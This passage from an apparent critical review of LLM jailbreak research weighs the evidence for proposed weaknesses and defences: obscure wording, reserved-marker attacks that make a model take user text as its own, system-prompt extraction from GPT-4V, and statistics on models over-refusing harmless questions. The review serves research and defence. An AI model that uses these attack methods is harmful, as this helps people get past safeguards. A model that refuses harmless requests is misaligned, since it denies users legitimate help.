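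Sun and colleagues conclude that the more a model refuses harmless questions, the better it resists jailbreaks and misuse. Their figures only weakly support this for jailbreaks. Across all 16 models, the correlation between refusing harmless questions and refusing jailbreak prompts is about 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without the three Llama2 models, it is slightly negative. GPT-4 and WizardLM-13b refused most jailbreak prompts and few harmless questions, while Mistral-7b and PaLM 2 did badly on both tests. A developer can evidently improve a model on either test without making it worse on the other.

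The team suggests that models over-refuse because they may have learned only shallow cues, such as dangerous-sounding words. This could also help explain jailbreaks, since a model that reacts to particular words might miss a harmful request that avoids them. But the XSTest questions can only show that alarming words trigger unnecessary refusals. To show that models miss harmful requests without such words, the team would have had to remove the words from harmful requests while keeping the meaning the same.

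By 2025, over-refusal seemed to be less of a problem. Huang, Gao and colleagues found that most models completely refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests, and completely or partially refused fewer than 10%. The Claude models refused more. The team calls the low refusal rates significant progress since *TrustLLM*, but it used different questions and judged replies differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

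### Which proposed weaknesses did the papers test?

Together with *ObscurePrompt*, these papers propose five distinct weaknesses in safety training:

| Proposed weakness | Source | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure wording makes harmful requests harder to recognise | *ObscurePrompt* | Partial: internal states of one model, but no success rates for the same prompts in plain wording |
| A model's own system prompt is effective material for a jailbreak | Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Direct: the method failed without the system prompt, in an unreported number of runs |
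| Safety training relies on coherent text | Wu and colleagues, 2024 | None |
| A model can mistake a user's text for its own | Zhou and colleagues | Fairly direct: reply openings fit the explanation on Llama2-70b but mostly not on GPT-4 |
| Refusals depend on alarming words | Sun and colleagues | Indirect: refusals of harmless questions |

Obscure wording and incoherent text are both out-of-distribution inputs, so evidence for one gives some support to the other. The remaining three don't require unfamiliar text. In *Virtual Context*, for example, the wording can be ordinary, and safety training fails because the model attributes the text to the wrong author.

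Most of the attacks also include techniques that press a model to comply, so competing objectives could explain some of the successes, whichever weakness a paper proposes. The best defence depends on the weakness an attack exploits. More varied safety training might help against obscure or incoherent text, while a company could block reserved markers in users' messages without retraining its model.

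## Which defences did the papers test, and how well did they work?

Huang and colleagues tested two defences against their obscure prompts, paraphrasing and perplexity filtering. In the 2023 GPT-4V study, Wu and colleagues tested two more, safety system prompts and policy restatement. All four alter or screen the text that reaches the model, so a company can add them to a finished product without further training.

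### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing defence uses a second language model to reword every message before it reaches the target model. This should stop attacks that depend on particular wording without changing the meaning of honest requests.

Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as paraphrasers, on prompts that combined obscure wording with all four borrowed jailbreak techniques. These are the attack success rates:

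| Target model | No defence | ChatGPT as paraphraser | GPT-4 as paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 100.0% | 69.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama2-7b | 83.7% | 40.4% | 31.0% |
| Llama2-70b | 75.3% | 24.4% | 27.9% |
| Llama3-8b | 52.5% | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama3-70b | 22.5% | 26.5% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | 86.3% | 52.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 29.9% | 17.7% |

With paraphrasing, the attack success rate fell in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and paraphraser. It rose slightly in the other two, both with ChatGPT as the paraphraser, although the team writes that it fell for all models. The rise when GPT-4 was the target is less than one percentage point and could easily be chance. Averaged over the seven models, the success rate dropped from 64% to 37% with ChatGPT as the paraphraser and to 35% with GPT-4.

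Paraphrasing cut the attack's successes by more than 40% on average, and by about two thirds on Llama2-70b, even though nobody had designed it to counter obscure wording. But more than half of the attacks on ChatGPT still worked, so a developer couldn't rely on paraphrasing alone. The abstract's claim that the attack maintains its efficacy against both defences is true of paraphrasing only in the sense that many attacks still got through.

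Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the plainer wording of the paraphrased prompts. The paraphraser may also have weakened the borrowed techniques, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The paper also describes the paraphraser's instruction inconsistently, in one passage as an ordinary request to reword the text and in another as a request to make it more obscure, which is the attack's own procedure. With the second instruction, the experiment would have tested an extra round of the attack instead of a defence. The ordinary instruction is more likely because it fits the team's explanation of the results, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which one was used.

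The team also didn't measure how paraphrasing affects answers to harmless requests. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* by giving Vicuna-7B 1,000 ordinary instructions. Paraphrasing barely changed the average quality of the answers (3.27 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.28 without it), but each answer took a third longer. Its protection varied widely by attack. The share of attacks that failed rose from 4% to 86% for GCG and from 6% to 26% for AutoDAN, but fell from 10% to 2% for DeepInception.

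### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a plain request probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the tokens of an obscure version have probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/100 and 1/1000, its perplexity is 100. A filter that blocks requests with a perplexity above 50 would stop the obscure version but allow the plain one.

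Huang and colleagues used GPT-2, a small and much older model, to calculate the perplexity of several kinds of request. Obscure harmful prompts had a much higher average perplexity than harmless requests or plainly worded harmful ones, so a filter might be able to detect them. But the perplexities of the full attack prompts overlapped with those of harmless requests. The team infers that a filter could block harmless requests too, and concludes that its attack is robust to this defence.

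Whether that follows depends on the size of the overlap, and the team reports no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, only about 8% of the messages it blocks are attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 90% would be. The harmless requests in the comparison were also short questions that GPT-3.5 had generated in a single format, so they don't represent well what real users write.

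The 2024 version of the paper even contradicts the conclusion. In its limitations section, the team concedes that the attack tends to do worse against perplexity filtering because obscure text has high perplexity.

When Gao and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on Vicuna-7B, it stopped most GCG attacks, which add unreadable text to a request, but few of the more fluent ones, such as PAIR. The share of failed attacks rose from 4% to 78% for GCG, but only from 30% to 40% for PAIR. Answer quality on ordinary instructions fell from 3.28 to 2.25, as one would expect if the filter blocked many harmless requests. This supports Huang and colleagues' worry about ordinary users, but the test covered only one filter on one model and did not measure how many obscure prompts a filter would catch.

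In *Virtual Context*, Zhou and colleagues only measured perplexity. Their prompts scored about a hundred times lower than the same harmful requests on their own, so they expect the prompts to pass some perplexity filters. They did not run a filter, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested defences comprehensively, so the paper doesn't establish whether existing defences stop the attack.

### Safety system prompts and policy restatement

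A developer can write rules into the system prompt instead of training them into the model. Wu and colleagues wrote a policy against identifying real people or guessing their sensitive traits from a photograph. It defined the forbidden topics, listed questions for the model to check before answering, and specified the wording of a refusal.

They tried the policy on LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, with 170 photographs. The model came in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the team compressed each to 4 or 8 bits per parameter to save memory. They suspected that the model sometimes "forgot" its system prompt, so they also tested policy restatement, in which the model first answers a question about its own content policy and only then receives the real request. The table shows how often the model gave a person's name:

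| Version | Default prompt | Safety prompt | Default prompt, policy restated | Safety prompt, policy restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4-bit | 57.6% | 35.3% | 18.2% | 12.9% |
| 7B, 8-bit | 76.5% | 63.5% | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| 13B, 4-bit | 44.7% | 4.1% | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| 13B, 8-bit | 67.1% | 8.2% | 32.9% | 11.8% |

The safety prompt worked well on the larger model and poorly on the smaller one. Restating the policy helped most where the safety prompt had failed, but it made the larger model worse when combined with the safety prompt. On the 13B, 4-bit version, adding the restatement raised failures from about 7 photographs to about 29. Wu and colleagues say that restatement brings no notable benefit when the model's replies are already safe, which understates this harm.

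A low rate in the table doesn't always mean the model refused. With the default prompt, restatement cut the naming rate sharply on all four versions, yet the model explicitly refused no more than 8.2% of the time. Most of its replies must have neither named anyone nor declined, so restatement may have worked more by confusing the model or changing the subject than by reminding it of a rule.

The two model sizes differed just as much on sensitive traits. The safety prompt cut the larger model's rate of inferring a person's mental state from 97% to 11% in the 4-bit version and from 100% to 36% in the 8-bit version, while the smaller model's rate stayed above 90% in both. The team counted only accurate inferences as successes, but doesn't explain how the human evaluators could know a stranger's mental state from a photograph.

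All these tests used plain requests, not the team's own attack on GPT-4V. LLaVA-1.5 with its default prompt never refused to name anyone, whereas GPT-4V refused every plain request without help. The experiment therefore shows that written rules can partly replace missing safety training in a model that follows instructions well. It included no jailbreaks, so it can't support the abstract's statement that good system prompts significantly reduce jailbreak success rates. The team also didn't check whether the policy made the model refuse harmless questions about photographs.

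### Recommendations, ethics statements and disclosure

Zhou and colleagues make the most specific recommendation, which is that companies include attacks on reserved markers in their red-teaming. Wu and colleagues recommend well-designed system prompts and call for stronger protection generally. Huang and colleagues call for models that resist harmful requests in both original and paraphrased form, but don't propose a way to train them.

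*Virtual Context* and the 2024 version of *ObscurePrompt* have very similar ethics statements. Both teams say they followed ethical standards, ran their experiments in a controlled environment and hope to encourage developers to make models safer. Neither statement discusses whether the benefit of publishing an attack outweighs the help it gives attackers. The 2023 GPT-4V study has no ethics statement.

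Security researchers often warn a company privately before they publish a weakness in its product. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report doing so, and the ethics statement in *Virtual Context* doesn't mention it. They may have contacted the companies anyway. The omission matters most in the GPT-4V study, because Wu and colleagues had extracted confidential text from a commercial product. They finished their experiments by 20 October 2023 and published in November, so OpenAI had little time to respond even if they had warned it.

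### Training a model to infer intent

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tested prompted defences against real jailbreaks, which the GPT-4V study did not do. They also proposed a defence that trains a model to write down what the user is trying to achieve before it answers. For the open models, the small training set combines 100 disguised harmful requests with about 500 harmless ones, so that the model learns to state the intent in every case and not only when it is about to refuse.

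The table gives success rates for PAIR, the automated attack that revises its prompt after each reply, on 100 harmful requests:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Written safety reminder | 48% | 97% | 74% |
| Written instruction to analyse intent | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| Extra training on plain harmful requests | 98% | 100% | 96% |
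| Training to infer intent | 19% | 22% | 40% |

The written reminder, which resembles a safety system prompt, did little for two of the three models. Extra safety training on plain requests didn't help either, which fits the view that safety training fails to carry over to inputs unlike its examples. Training on intent worked much better. No attack in the study succeeded against it more than 49% of the time, and attackers needed more tries than against any other defence.

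These rates count only replies that a judge model gave the maximum harm score of 10. GPT-4.1 mini's replies to PAIR still averaged 6.5 after the training, so many of the other 60% were probably harmful to some degree.

The side effects were modest. Accuracy on three reasoning tests changed by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points, depending on the test and the model. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused the harmless but alarming questions of XSTest less often than before, whereas the extra training on plain requests made false refusals much more common. The written reminder unexpectedly lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on a difficult science test by 34 points.

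Intent training offers much less protection once an attacker has the model's parameters. Yeo and colleagues found that such an attacker could still disable many refusals, though this took stronger interference, which also damaged the model. Llama's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 70.3% to 60.7%.

The written instruction to analyse intent stopped every attack that Gao and colleagues tried on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2, including PAIR. In tests by Yeo and colleagues on Qwen, however, PAIR got past it 89% of the time. The two teams used different models, requests and criteria for success. Yeo and colleagues stress that the defence can fail when an attacker has enough tries.

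### Safety training beyond the first words

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues start from an earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. A model learns to open with a refusal, but if something gets it past the opening, it chooses later words much as it did before safety training. The researchers argue that the training signal is strongest at the start of a reply and fades with each further token.

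Their remedy compares the model before and after safety training, finds the tokens that the older model still prefers in dangerous contexts, and trains the newer model away from them. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the success rate of GCG from 51.0% to 0.4%, and that of attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply from 23.0% to 0.5%. A simpler method from 2024 had already cut these rates to 1.6% and 0.8%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the new technique.

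*Virtual Context* makes a model treat the user's text as the start of its own reply. A model whose safety training extends beyond the opening of a reply should be harder to jailbreak this way, but Bach and colleagues didn't test that attack.

### Keeping internal states within a boundary

Gao and colleagues, who include Xiangliang Zhang, the corresponding author of *ObscurePrompt*, pursued the idea of an internal boundary much further than that paper did. They analysed more than 30,000 prompts on Vicuna-7B and found that successful jailbreaks push the model's internal states out of the region where it recognises harm. Their defence pushes the states back while the model runs, by adjusting individual numbers in a few layers:

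x′ = α × tanh(β × (x − μ)) + μ

Here x is the original number, μ is the layer's average on a sample of harmful requests, and α and β are settings that software tunes. The tanh function is nearly straight close to zero and levels off further out. With suitable settings, numbers near the average hardly change, while extreme ones are pulled to within α of it.

According to the abstract, the defence stops over 98% of attacks on average. In the paper's main comparison, it stopped 92% to 100% of each kind of attack on Llama-2. On Vicuna-7B, it stopped 100% of GCG attacks, but only 76% of PAIR, 58% of DeepInception and 44% of AutoDAN attacks. Those eight results average 84%, so the abstract's figure must include other tests. Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to Vicuna's lack of dedicated safety training, which leaves it without a clear boundary to enforce. The defence barely changed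 answer quality or speed.

Their analysis also casts doubt on the plot in *ObscurePrompt*. Harmful and harmless requests looked separable in samples of about 100 prompts of each kind, but with thousands of prompts they overlapped in most layers. Huang and colleagues drew their boundary from 100 harmful requests on a different model, so it may look clear partly because the sample was small.

### Separate filters and classifiers

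A company can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program check the user's message, the model's reply or both. The program may look for forbidden phrases or use a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Yeo and colleagues also tested classifiers and report that these gave limited protection and caused refusals of harmless requests.

In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 studies and tested nine defences on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. An output filter that looks for refusals and forbidden phrases substantially reduced harmful replies but made answers to ordinary open-ended questions much worse. A detector that examines the model's internal calculations reduced the attack success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. A third defence, which adds optimised safety text to the prompt, appeared to help or harm depending on which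 program judged the replies. Some defences also turned replies that would have been safe into harmful ones.

Without any defence, attacks turned a safe reply into a harmful one for about 20% of the requests, both on models available only through an interface and on open ones. But on the open models, an attack's rewording more often prevented a harmful answer that the original request would have produced, sometimes because the model no longer understood the request. Paraphrasing as a defence may also work partly because it garbles requests, which would make replies worse for honest users too.

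Hong and colleagues point out that external checks can miss a concealed intention and slow the service down. If the model can also take actions, an output check can't undo those it has already taken.
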